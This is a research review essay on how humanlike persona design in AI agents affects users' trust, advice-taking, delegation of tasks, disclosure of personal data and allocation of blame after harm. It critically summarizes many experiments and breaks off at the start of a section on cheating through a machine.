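Humanlike design may affect trust differently in different countries, which the overall figures would not show. Humanlike versions raised stated trust in Brazil, but the version with humanlike design and a factual manner lowered it in Japan. Both results are exploratory. Only about 100 people per country saw each version, and the researchers looked at several outcomes in six countries, so a few differences would turn up by chance. Because of an upload error, they also didn't register their analysis plan before collecting data. These results justify larger studies in both countries, but it would be premature to design agents around them.

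*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reported a similar result for decision-support AI. Eight combinations of humanlike cues reliably changed how human the agent seemed but had no direct effect on trust. A humanlike communication style, for instance, raised perceived human-likeness from 3.71 to 4.00. The researchers then used perceived human-likeness as their main predictor, reasoning that people react differently to the same cue. That is a reasonable way to study individual differences, but it gives up the advantage of random assignment.

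### Stated trust and actual behaviour

In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said on a questionnaire that they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't take more of its advice on a quiz. The link between perceived consciousness and trust therefore depended on how the researchers measured trust.

Part of the explanation may be that people answer a question about trust "in general" based on their overall attitude to AI. An AI enthusiast might rate ChatGPT highly for both consciousness and trust, but still ignore its advice on whether Germany or Colombia has more people. When the researchers asked specifically about trust in the quiz advice, the correlation with perceived consciousness fell to 0.11.

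People's stated trust still predicted their behaviour fairly well, especially when the question was about the task at hand. Trust in the quiz advice correlated at 0.58 with taking it, and general trust correlated at 0.41. But a questionnaire that predicts behaviour can mislead researchers about what causes that behaviour.

Experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni found a sharper split. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four of them:

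- In a trivia quiz, the more humanlike people rated an AI agent, the less they changed their answers to match its own.
- When a voice agent gave its view on moral choices, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you, people liked the humanlike version better but listened more to the robotic one.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, people became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent and stayed steady with a robotic one.
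- In a simulated self-driving car, people didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the results to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If that is right, making an agent more humanlike can remove one reason people listen to it. The university's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how strong the evidence is. The trivia result is also a correlation with people's ratings, and the prisoner's dilemma has more to do with retaliation than with confidence in anyone's work. Still, the direction of the results is consistent with the negative link between perceived experience and advice-taking, and is the opposite of what the driving simulator results would suggest.

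In these studies, humanlike cues have mostly affected people's decisions less than their opinions. With Iris, however, the heart-rate and startle measures showed a clear effect and the questionnaire didn't, though those measures capture physical reactions rather than decisions.

People's decisions can also stay the same because nothing in the experiment could have changed them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the AI's advice, but donations were the same in all three groups. Since advice made no difference, the result probably reflects how settled people's views on donating were more than how much they trusted the adviser.

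### Does perceived agency or competence do the work?

One explanation for these findings is that perceived agency produces trust. People rely on a system that seems to think and plan, so a humanlike cue helps if it makes the system seem to do more of both. The alternative is that people care about competence at the job, so humanlike cues matter only when they also signal competence. Perceived agency and competence are easy to confuse because a system that plans well is usually more useful, but a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is very competent at arithmetic but doesn't plan, and an agent could seem to plan a lot and still be bad at booking train tickets.

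Most of the evidence so far fits both explanations. The intelligence ratings in the ChatGPT study mixed planning and deciding with knowing and remembering, and the scale for Iris did much the same. In the six-country experiment, neither perceived intelligence nor perceived competence changed, so under either explanation, trust should have stayed the same.

The companion video that Chen and colleagues tested raised ratings of reasoning and remembering but didn't increase trust or reliance, which suggests that perceived agency alone isn't enough to increase either. Viewers of the tool video reported more trust, even though that video didn't raise perceived mental capacities, perhaps because describing suitable tasks directly signals competence.

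The near-zero change in advice-taking isn't decisive, because the companion video raised ratings of emotional capacities as well as intelligence. Both rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9 points on a scale of 1 to 100. If the corrected figures from the ChatGPT study were causal, the rise in perceived intelligence would increase advice-taking by about 4 percentage points and the rise in perceived experience would reduce it by about 4. The expected net change would be close to zero, which matches the result. This is only a rough check, because the video study counted intentions and free will as emotional capacities, so the two studies' ratings don't match closely. It does show that perceived agency could still have an effect that is hidden when a cue suggests both thoughts and feelings.

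Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested competence more directly in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*. They instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, competence. Fifty-eight people each had 18 interactions with different combinations of the two and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows how ratings changed from the minimal to the maximal level.

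| What the researchers raised | Human-likeness | Perceived competence | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable change | +2.97 | +2.31 |

Competence raised trust a great deal, nearly four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human but raised trust only a little, mostly between minimal and medium warmth. An agent that is already reasonably polite would probably gain little trust from being warmer.

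Warmth may have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent, since people rated the warmer chatbot slightly higher on competence, by 0.40 points. When the researchers raised competence, trust went up by about 0.78 points for every point of perceived competence. At that rate, the 0.40-point difference would explain about half of warmth's effect on trust. The other half is evidence against the claim that humanlike cues matter only when they signal competence, unless people gave the chatbot they liked higher ratings on every question.

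These results are stated opinions from young people recruited in and around a university. The minimal-competence chatbot was also meant to be less capable, so the large effect on trust partly reflects people noticing poor answers, as they should. The effect doesn't show how people would respond to an agent that sounds capable but gets things wrong.

Almost no experiments have fairly tested perceived agency on its own. Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) tried to do so in *Mind in the Machine*. They used Cozmo, a small toy-like robot, which gave 49 students advice as they chose which clothes they preferred and which price tag had the bigger discount. They varied how much agency and how much experience Cozmo appeared to have, but the agency manipulation failed because students credited the robot with about as much agency in either case.

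Among the 34 students whose expectations of robots the researchers had measured, those who met a high-agency Cozmo changed their minds more on the discount questions if it displayed little feeling than if it displayed a lot. This is weak evidence at best, because each group had only eight or nine students, but it matches the pattern in the ChatGPT study. On the clothing questions, a robot that expressed more feeling changed more minds in the full sample, but the effect disappeared among these 34.

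The difference between clothes and discounts makes sense if people look for signs of competence, which depend on the task. Feelings might seem to help an agent judge a jumper but hinder it in calculating a percentage. Colombatto and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see emotional AI as volatile or biased when they want facts, but value a capacity for emotion when they want advice about relationships or mental health. A warm persona could therefore make the same agent seem better at drafting a condolence letter but no better, or even slightly worse, at checking a bank statement.

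## Do people hand more decisions and personal data to humanlike agents?

People can evaluate advice before they follow it, but they delegate a task before they see the work, so they have to rely more on what they already believe about the agent. A persona might therefore matter more for delegation than for advice. It might also matter for personal data, which people hand over before they know what will happen to it.

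### A card game with an assistant

Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, tested how a name affects delegation with a card game that 660 people played online for money. Each round has 35 cards. One green card is worth 10 tokens, one blue card 24 and one red card 40, and the other 32 are worth nothing. A token is worth 10 cents. Only the green card lies face up, so a player can always take 10 tokens but needs a search to find anything better. There are two ways to search:

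- A player who searches alone chooses the probability of success, E, and pays 25E² tokens. If the search succeeds, all the cards turn over and the player can take the red one. If it fails, the player gets the green one.
- A player who delegates pays nothing. The assistant succeeds at a fixed rate, but when it succeeds it takes the blue card and never the red one. If it fails, it takes the green one.

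Searching alone earns 40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E² tokens on average. The best choice is E = 0.6, which earns 19 tokens, or $1.90. An assistant with success rate e earns 24e + 10(1 − e) tokens on average, which is more than 19 when e is above 9/14, or about 64%. Everyone played ten rounds with an assistant that succeeded 60% of the time and ten with one that succeeded 80% of the time. Players would therefore earn the most on average by delegating every round to the 80% assistant and none to the 60% one. The wrong choice costs an average of 6 cents a round with the weaker assistant and 22 cents with the stronger one.

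Yang and colleagues told some players that the assistant was a computer program and others that it was a person who had taken part earlier. They named it Jennifer or Charles, or gave it no name. The assistants were otherwise identical, including their search results.

| Assistant | Delegation at 60% success | Delegation at 80% success | Earnings per round at 60% | Earnings per round at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
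| Program, no name | 62.5% | 74.1% | $1.65 | $1.94 |
| Program, Jennifer | 62.4% | 69.6% | $1.65 | $1.87 |
| Program, Charles | 57.7% | 67.7% | $1.65 | $1.85 |
| Person, no name | 53.2% | 63.0% | $1.65 | $1.87 |
| Person, Jennifer | 53.9% | 69.4% | $1.73 | $1.90 |
| Person, Charles | 61.7% | 69.0% | $1.68 | $1.87 |

Overall, players delegated more to programs than to people, by 61% to 56% with the weaker assistant and 70% to 67% with the stronger one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hüholt (2026) found the same preference in two experiments with 5,639 people. They were more willing to hand a real donation decision to an AI than to another person, though one might expect people to insist on a human for such a decision. If people delegate less to other people than to machines, resembling a person can't be the main reason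 they delegate to machines.

Giving the program a name raised its rating for seeming human from 2.3 to about 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but didn't make players delegate more. With the stronger assistant, players delegated less to the programs named Jennifer and Charles than to the nameless one. When the assistants were human, names raised delegation from 63% to about 69%.

These differences are less certain than the paper's simple comparisons suggest. Their p-values are so low that the tests must have treated a player's ten rounds as independent. But someone who likes to delegate will do so in most rounds, so ten choices by one player provide less information than single choices by ten players. In the paper's regressions, which account for this, the estimated effect of a name on delegation to the stronger program is −5 or −6 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals from about −13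 to +3. The true effect could be zero, but a large increase is unlikely. With the weaker program, an increase of up to 9 points remains possible.

Yang and colleagues also report that only women responded to names, and suggest that designers might take users' gender into account. That would be premature, because splitting the data by the player's gender produced 16 estimates of a name's effect, and only three were significant at the 5% level. Only one of those three concerned a program, with women delegating 13 points less to the weaker program when it was named Charles.

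Names made no difference to earnings with the weaker program but seemed to cost players 7 to 9 cents a round with the stronger one. Delegating 6 percentage points more often would account for little more than a cent of that loss for a player who searches well, so the rest must come from poor searching or luck. The paper also overstates how much players lost through bad choices, because it gives the best possible average earnings as $2.10 and $3.40 a round, while its own formula gives $1.90 and $2.12.

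The assistants in this game never said anything, so their persona consisted only of a name. In a second study with 637 people, names didn't change how helpful and competent the program seemed, but raising its success rate from 60% to 80% did. If people delegate according to competence, a name alone should have very little effect on delegation, and a persona that also made the program seem more capable could have more.

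### Handing over writing

*The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* reports a survey of 1,007 people, followed by a writing experiment with 397 that tested something closer to a full persona. Luther and Kimmerle also describe the survey in *Handing over the Pen*. In it, Americans rated how much AI help they would want with eight personal and professional writing tasks, on a four-point scale. Those who saw AI as more trustworthy and more humanlike wanted to delegate more. Seeing AI as intelligent or as a social actor didn't predict willingness to delegate.

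The result for intelligence is surprising, since people would be expected to prefer an intelligent AI for writing. It may arise because the regression also includes trustworthiness. If people trust an AI because they think it is intelligent, trustworthiness will account for much of the effect of intelligence, so perceived intelligence could still matter. The survey also suggests that perceived human-likeness is linked to delegation in a way that trust doesn't fully explain, though using AI a lot for writing may lead people to see it as more human.

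The experiment addresses that last problem by randomly varying how humanlike the AI was. Participants used the AI for a personal and a professional writing task. The humanlike design made it seem more trustworthy, intelligent, emotionally engaging and socially present. People who used that design also wrote more prompts and kept more of the AI's text, especially in professional tasks. So a humanlike design can cause people to let an AI do more of their work.

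Some of this is reliance rather than delegation, because people kept text they had already read. The extra prompts are also ambiguous, since a person might send another prompt to hand over the next paragraph or to complain about the last one.

Participants also tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, particularly in professional tasks and when it was humanlike. This could affect the permissions people give later. For example, someone who thinks an agent only polished their emails, when it wrote most of them, may see little risk in letting it send the next batch.

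### Why writing might differ from advice

These results differ from those on advice, where people who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent followed it more often and people who saw it as more able to have experiences followed it less often. They also differ from the six-country trust game, in which a humanlike design had almost no effect on how much money people sent.

One possible reason is that a quiz question, unlike an email, has a right answer. A humanlike manner is direct evidence that an AI can write like a person, but not that it knows the population of Colombia. However, this explanation suggests that the effect should be largest for personal messages, where a human touch matters most, and the experiment found a larger effect in professional tasks. People may want to write personal messages themselves, however good the AI is.

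Writers can also delete a bad sentence before anyone sees it, whereas a player in the trust game can't get the money back. A small increase in goodwill towards the AI might be enough to make someone keep a paragraph but not enough to make them risk money.

The most convincing explanation is that the humanlike design in the writing experiment raised perceived intelligence, while the one in the trust game didn't change perceived competence. But the writing experiment changed several perceptions at once, so it can't show that perceived intelligence caused the result. Emotional engagement alone might make people write more prompts, since people in the six-country study also sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot.

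### When the task seems human

People's wishes also depend on the task. Hüholt's dissertation includes a chapter, written with three colleagues, that compares tasks people associate with humans to tasks they associate with computers. The chapter reports 624 participants in total, although the samples analysed in its three main experiments add up to 445.

In a laboratory experiment, 113 people watched two versions of a chatbot and chose the one they preferred. The more humanlike version called itself "I", greeted the user, expressed emotion and used emoticons. Sixty-three percent chose this version when the chatbot discussed mental health problems, but only 30% did when it controlled lights and heating.

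Researchers looked for the reason in an online experiment with 153 people, who imagined getting help with coding, searching for information, diagnosing a mental health condition and judging moral responsibility. Participants wanted a helper to have more capacity for experience (the ability to feel) for the diagnosis and the moral judgement than for the other two tasks (4.14 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale). They wanted about the same high level of agency (the ability to think and plan) for all four, at just over 6. People apparently want a helper's capacity to feel to depend on the task. This is awkward for a general-purpose agent such as a dot, which might discuss a user's insomnia and then turn down the thermostat in the same persona.

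In the third experiment, 179 students used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for two computer-like tasks (coding and searching for information) and two humanlike ones (discussing mental health and a moral question). They saw more mind in the model during the humanlike tasks, rating it 0.30 points higher for experience and 0.13 points higher for agency, but they trusted it 0.16 points less.

In the mediation analysis, higher perceived agency and experience went with higher trust. Together they offset about 0.07 points of what would otherwise have been a 0.22-point fall in trust, so something else about the humanlike tasks reduced it. One possible reason is that people can run code to see whether it works but can't check a moral opinion that way. GPT-3.5 may also have been worse at the humanlike tasks.

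Perceived experience was linked to more trust among the students but to less advice-taking in the ChatGPT quiz. The type of task could explain the difference. So could the measure, because the quiz recorded behaviour and the students only rated their trust. The experiment with students didn't measure delegation either.

Expecting AI to have humanlike abilities might also affect which tasks people delegate, even if it doesn't affect how many. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, registered an experiment in which people choose whether to give mathematical tasks to a human or an AI. The model behind it predicts that people with this expectation will use AI for tasks where it may do worse than humans, and fail to use it where it would do better. For example, someone might ask an agent to count the clauses in a long contract because they assume that an agent able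 to summarise the contract can also count its clauses.

### Letting an agent answer and accepting its answer

Most of these studies look at either whether people delegate or whether they use answers they have already seen. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both decisions in the same people. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. Before each round, each team picked two agents, which they knew only by nicknames such as Magicarp.

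For some questions, a moderator read out clues, starting with the hardest, and any human or AI player could buzz in at any time. A team that answered wrongly before the end of the question lost five points and its chance to answer. Each agent decided when to buzz, so leaving it unmuted meant delegating that decision without seeing its answer. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

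On other questions, the team had time to confer. Players first agreed on their own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each agent, and finally decided what to submit. Muted agents still gave suggestions on these questions, so a team could use an agent's advice without letting it act.

An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team of players would mute it. But when teams revised an answer, they mostly relied on agreement between the agents (55% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35%), and rarely cited an agent's reputation (2%).

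Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But in 73% of cases, teams muted an agent too late, often after it had lost them points. In 18%, they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average, and lost the benefit of its later answers.

Teams did better when they could see the answers. In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.5% of cases and missed a correct suggestion in 3.7%. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 60.7% of the time.

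Switching an agent on for the rest of a game is a small standing permission, and the tournament suggests that people can manage one reasonably well if they see the agent's mistakes. But these players had unusually good information because they were experts and heard the correct answer within moments. Someone whose agent files insurance claims might wait weeks to learn that a claim was wrong. With so little evidence about reliability, a persona could influence delegation more than it would in a quiz, though the tournament didn't test this because its agents had little persona beyond their nicknames.

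### Card numbers and the machine heuristic

Handing over personal data raises a different worry from losing a few cents on a bad search result, as a player might. Someone who shares a card number or admits to heavy drinking also has to consider what the recipient will do with the information or think of them.

People may be more willing to share personal data with machines because machines seem less human. Sundar and Kim (2019) proposed in *Machine Heuristic* that people use a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people looked for a plane ticket online with help from either a machine or a human chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine.

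According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the difference was much larger among people who agreed with statements expressing the rule of thumb, and those who didn't believe in it treated the two agents alike. Participants reported only whether they intended to give their card details, and they might behave differently with a real card.

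Sundar suggests that people trust machines with data because they think machines don't gossip or plan to misuse it. If so, a very humanlike agent could lose some of this trust, because a persona makes it seem less like a machine. A user might willingly type a card number into a plain payment form but hesitate when a chatty character asks for it. But the experiment compared a machine with a person, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a humanlike machine less than a plain one.

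The rule of thumb that software won't gossip can also mislead people. The company that runs the software can store their data, and a criminal can build a convincing imitation. Sundar warns that scammers could exploit people's trust in machines. A plain, mechanical design could therefore encourage too much sharing, just as a friendly persona could.

### Does fear of judgement make people hold back?

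When information is embarrassing, people may worry more about what the listener thinks of them than about the information being stolen. Mind perception may therefore reduce disclosure, because people may expect an agent that seems able to feel to react with disgust or disappointment.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2014 experiment with Ellie, an on-screen virtual interviewer who asked about subjects such as guilt and painful memories. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told some participants that Ellie was fully automated and others that a person in the next room was watching and controlling her. Whatever participants were told, a person actually controlled Ellie in some interviews and software did in others. This let the researchers separate the effect of believing that someone was listening from the effect of how Ellie behaved.

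People who thought Ellie was automated said they were less reluctant to disclose and tried less hard to make a good impression. Who actually controlled her made no difference to either. Abrams (2014) reports in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* that people who thought she was automated also showed more intense sadness on video, which is harder to explain as an effect of how people answer questionnaires. One of them described the experience as "way better than talking to a person". A participant who thought people were listening said that he or she would have said a lot more otherwise.

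The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. They dropped at least 55 for answering incorrectly when asked whether a human or a computer controlled Ellie. These exclusions undermine random assignment, though they make sense if the aim is to study people who held the intended belief. People who suspect that someone is behind a supposedly automated interviewer may be more guarded in general. If so, dropping them would make the group who believed in the automation look more open than it should.

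The main result is still plausible because it fits earlier work. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more to computers than through traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. They also describe interviews in which people write their answers on paper and seal them in an envelope. People are more honest this way even though the interviewer is present, so it seems to matter whether the interviewer learns the answers at the time.

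None of this shows that perceived experience makes people hold back, because the experiment changed whether people thought a real human was listening. A real human can remember a confession, repeat it or recognise the speaker later, and people can fear those consequences without seeing any mind in software. The participants who thought Ellie was automated also saw a very humanlike character, who nodded and told them she was sorry to hear about their troubles, yet they opened up more than those who thought a person was controlling her.

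The fear of being judged may also depend more on perceived agency than on perceived experience. In the 2007 mind survey, memory and morality belonged to agency, and a judge needs both more than a capacity for pain or hunger. A person could feel judged by an agent that seems to have strict standards and a perfect memory but no feelings. And because most people rate chatbots' capacity for experience near the bottom of the scale, a fear that depends on it could affect only a minority of users.

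A fairer test would tell everyone that the interviewer is automated and vary only how humanlike it is. Some evidence suggests that people disclose less, or present themselves more favourably, to a face on a screen than to a bare voice or a text form, as one would expect if a humanlike appearance makes people feel watched. But Gratch and colleagues also review evidence that warm, attentive virtual characters build rapport and increase disclosure. A humanlike design could have both effects at once, and the net effect may depend on how sensitive the question is.

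### Agents that can pass information on

Unlike Ellie, an agent with access to a user's accounts can repeat to other people what the user told it in private. Someone who talks freely to an agent because no human is listening may therefore have a new reason to worry about what other people will think.

*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 450 people, who first supplied real personal information in a survey. An agent based on a language model then spoke for each person in a group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. The researchers varied whether the agent used the person's information freely, used only what the person was happy to share, or used none of it. They also varied whether it asked for approval before every message, only when it detected sensitive information, or never.

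When the agent used personal information without regard to people's preferences, they worried more about privacy, trusted it less and were less willing to use it. An agent that respected their preferences caused no more concern than one that used no personal information, and people were most willing to use that agent. They objected to an agent that might tell colleagues or relatives something they would have kept quiet, rather than to personalisation itself.

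Agents that asked for approval only when information was sensitive softened the bad effects of careless personalisation more than agents that asked every time, even though asking every time formally gives people more control. Zhang and colleagues found that people felt more in control when the agent asked selectively. This may be because requests to approve routine messages feel like chores, while a request about a sensitive message shows that the agent has detected the problem. However, the agent can ask only about information it identifies as sensitive, so people may have less control than they feel they have.

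People also gave their ratings after they had supplied their data and watched the agent use it, so the ratings measure willingness to continue more than the initial decision to share. Because the experiment didn't vary the agent's persona, it can't show whether a warmer character would have made people more forgiving of a leak or more upset by it.

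## Who is blamed when an agent does harm, and does that affect delegation?

Suppose a manager connects a work mailbox to a dot, picks "Allow all actions" and asks it to send the new salary list to Sam. The address book contains two people called Sam, and the dot sends the file to the one who works for a client. The employees on the list could blame at least three parties: the manager, who gave a vague instruction and had switched off the prompt that might have caught the mistake; the dot, which chose the address; and the developer, who released an agent that doesn't check an ambiguous name before sending an attachment outside the firm.

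In the standard theory, how much blame each of them gets depends partly on the kind of mind people see in it. As in the 2007 survey, people assign more blame to something when they see more agency in it, and more protection from harm when they see more experience. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) explains that something able to consider consequences and affect its surroundings can be responsible for its actions, while something that can feel has a claim to dignified treatment. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) go further in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, arguing that moral judgement in general rests on a template of two minds, one that acts and one that suffers.

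The employees are clearly the ones who suffer here. Someone who thinks the dot understood the file and decided where to send it should blame it more than someone who thinks of it as a mail-merge program. Someone who thinks the dot can feel needn't blame it more, but might object if the manager shouted at it. The theory doesn't specify how much blame remains for the manager and the developer. People who blame the dot more could blame the others less, or they could blame everyone more.

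Perceived agency can't be the only thing that matters, though. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. Of the 14 AI systems, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest, about level with a chimpanzee. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, which scored highest on agency, scored relatively low here. A car, unlike a Diplomacy program, can kill someone, so people probably also consider how much damage a system could do. If so, an agent with a mailbox and a payment card should attract more blame than a chatbot with the same persona.

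How much people blame a bot is separate from who is legally liable, since a bot has no money to pay damages. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, her family sued the state and the city for negligence, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*.

### Does blame for the AI come off the company's share?

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether seeing a mind in an AI shifts blame away from the people behind it. In the first of three studies, 180 people read scenarios based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas, and divided responsibility between four parties. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale,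 the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points lower.

Perceived experience predicted the AI's share of the blame better than perceived agency did (4.1 points against 1.0), which is odd if responsibility depends on agency. Joo argues that an agent has to understand other people's feelings to grasp what it has done to them. But the average rating for experience was 1.6 out of 7, so the few people who gave high ratings may have been unusual in other ways too.

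The other two studies varied the AI's description at random. In one, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status staff first in line for vaccines or censored important news. One humanlike version was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and has a dog. In the other study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was Tony, who plays the guitar, has "situational awareness" and makes intentional decisions.

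| Who is at fault | Rating out of 7, plain AI | Rating out of 7, humanlike AI | Share of 100%, plain AI | Share of 100%, humanlike AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI management team | Not asked | Not asked | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

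The humanlike AI got more blame in both experiments, but it is much less clear that the company benefited. When shares of blame must add up to 100%, any increase for the AI reduces someone else's share, so a smaller share for the company doesn't mean that people thought it had done less wrong. When people could rate each party freely, the company's blame rating rose, if anything, though the rise could be due to chance.

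The video experiment also used lenient statistical tests. They were one-tailed, although Joo hadn't predicted which human party would escape blame. With two-tailed tests, neither the increase in blame for the AI nor the decrease for the company would be significant at the 5% level. There is still reasonable evidence that a humanlike description increases blame for the AI, since the free ratings don't depend on the choice of test, but the evidence that companies can avoid blame by giving an AI a persona is weak.

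In the vaccine and news experiment, describing the AI in humanlike terms had no detectable effect on how much people trusted it. Apparently, people can see more of a mind in a system and blame it more without trusting it more or less, at least once it has done something wrong.

Joo didn't ask participants to judge a user who had handed over the task, so these results don't show how much they would blame the manager. But handing over a task seems to reduce blame. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed the driver of an ordinary car more than the user of an autonomous one for identical harm, and soldiers who did harm themselves more than soldiers who left the job to a robot. As the human became less involved, blame moved to others. The manager might therefore be blamed less by saying that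 the dot did it, whether or not the dot has a persona.

### Why do people blame a more humanlike car less?

Research on self-driving cars suggests the opposite. Young and Monroe (2019), in *Autonomous Morals*, studied reactions to cars that must choose who dies. According to the summary by Guingrich and Graziano (2025) in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people who saw a more sophisticated mind in the car were less likely to blame it for hitting a pedestrian. People also tended to blame the car more harshly than a human driver, but describing its decision in terms of thoughts and feelings reduced the difference.

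Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards*, found something similar with 755 people in Germany. In their scenarios, a vehicle can't brake in time and must either hit an obstacle, which kills the person inside, or hit one or more pedestrians. People rated the action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). The average was 3.39 for a human driver and 2.86 for an autonomous vehicle. When the researchers introduced the vehicle as controlled by an intelligent driving system called "Alina", and then used only that name, the average rose to 3.11, closing nearly half the gap. The scale measured how justifiable the action was, which isn't quite the same as blame, but people probably wouldn't blame the car more for an action they found more justifiable.

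The conflict with Joo probably arises because the machines did different things. In a dilemma where someone dies either way, people are partly judging whether the AI driver was fit to choose, and seeing a mind in it makes it seem more fit. Labelling people as gorillas or showing a toddler a fatal accident has no justification, and seeing a mind in the AI suggests that it should have known better.

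It also matters whether people know who caused the harm. Another vehicle plainly caused the simulator crash in which people blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car, but often the cause is unclear. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* created such a case with 48 Japanese participants in their twenties. Each played a ten-round money game with a human, a robot and a computer. In every round, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way:

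- If only one player asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20.
- If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen.
- If both gave way, neither got anything.

The researchers falsely told participants that past players had averaged 500 yen. They had each partner ask for more in six rounds and give way in four, in random order. Someone who always asked for more would have earned 340 yen. So every participant fell short of 500 yen, and none could easily tell whether they or their partner had caused the shortfall.

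Participants who thought the robot had more agency were less inclined to see it as the cause of the mistake, while those who thought it had more experience held it more responsible. Neither link appeared with the computer. The researchers had reasoned that people find it hard to believe an intelligent partner made the mistake, but infer a motive when a partner has feelings. These are correlations in a small sample, but they would explain why people blame a machine with more agency less in some studies and more in others.

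Suppose the manager can't remember which Sam was in the instruction. If the dot seems clever, the manager may well think "I must have typed the wrong one" and so have little reason to tighten the dot's permissions. If someone then checks the log and finds that the instruction said only "Sam" and the dot picked the address, the mistake looks worse because the dot seemed clever.

### Handing over a moral choice

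These experiments concern blame after the harm is done. To test whether people delegate to avoid responsibility, researchers have to let them delegate beforehand, as Hüholt's donation experiments did. Participants could give $5 to buy a mosquito net for one child or $7 to provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both charities were highly rated, and the researchers carried out one in ten donations. Participants could instead leave the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group, but would then never learn the outcome.

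In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 7% of those offered a person. In the second, with 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people in both experiments kept the decision themselves, whether they were offered the AI or a person.

The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when the donation is real, since a hypothetical one carries little responsibility. Delegation to the AI did rise, from 25.9% to 29.7%, when the donation was real, but delegation to another person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt suggests that people may feel a duty to decide for themselves if the alternative is another human, whereas they can see an AI as a different and perhaps better procedure.

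People who delegated to the AI rated their own responsibility at 3.13 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for those who could have delegated but decided themselves. When the delegate was a human, the ratings were 3.21 and 3.97. Delegating may have made people feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the difference suggests that people think better of an AI when a good opinion of it is useful to them. Among people who could delegate to the AI, ratings of its capacity for experience also rose slightly with a real donation, from 1.70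 to 1.83, but they rose by 0.06 among those who couldn't. Ratings of agency didn't change reliably.

If this is right, wanting to delegate to an agent could lead people to see more of a mind in it, which could explain part of the link between perceived mind and delegation. Dong and Bocian (2024), whose work Hüholt reviews, found a similar bias after a transgression had occurred. People attributed more agency and responsibility to an AI when the transgression was their own than when it was someone else's.

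In the first experiment, participants who delegated to the AI more often said that it would make a better decision (30 of 68) than that they wanted to hand over responsibility (13 of 68). Of the 27 who delegated to a person, one gave the first reason and 12 gave the second. Hüholt thinks that the first reason is often an excuse, because participants knew almost nothing about how the AI decided. That is plausible, but some of them may have believed that the AI would decide better.

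### Cheating through a machine

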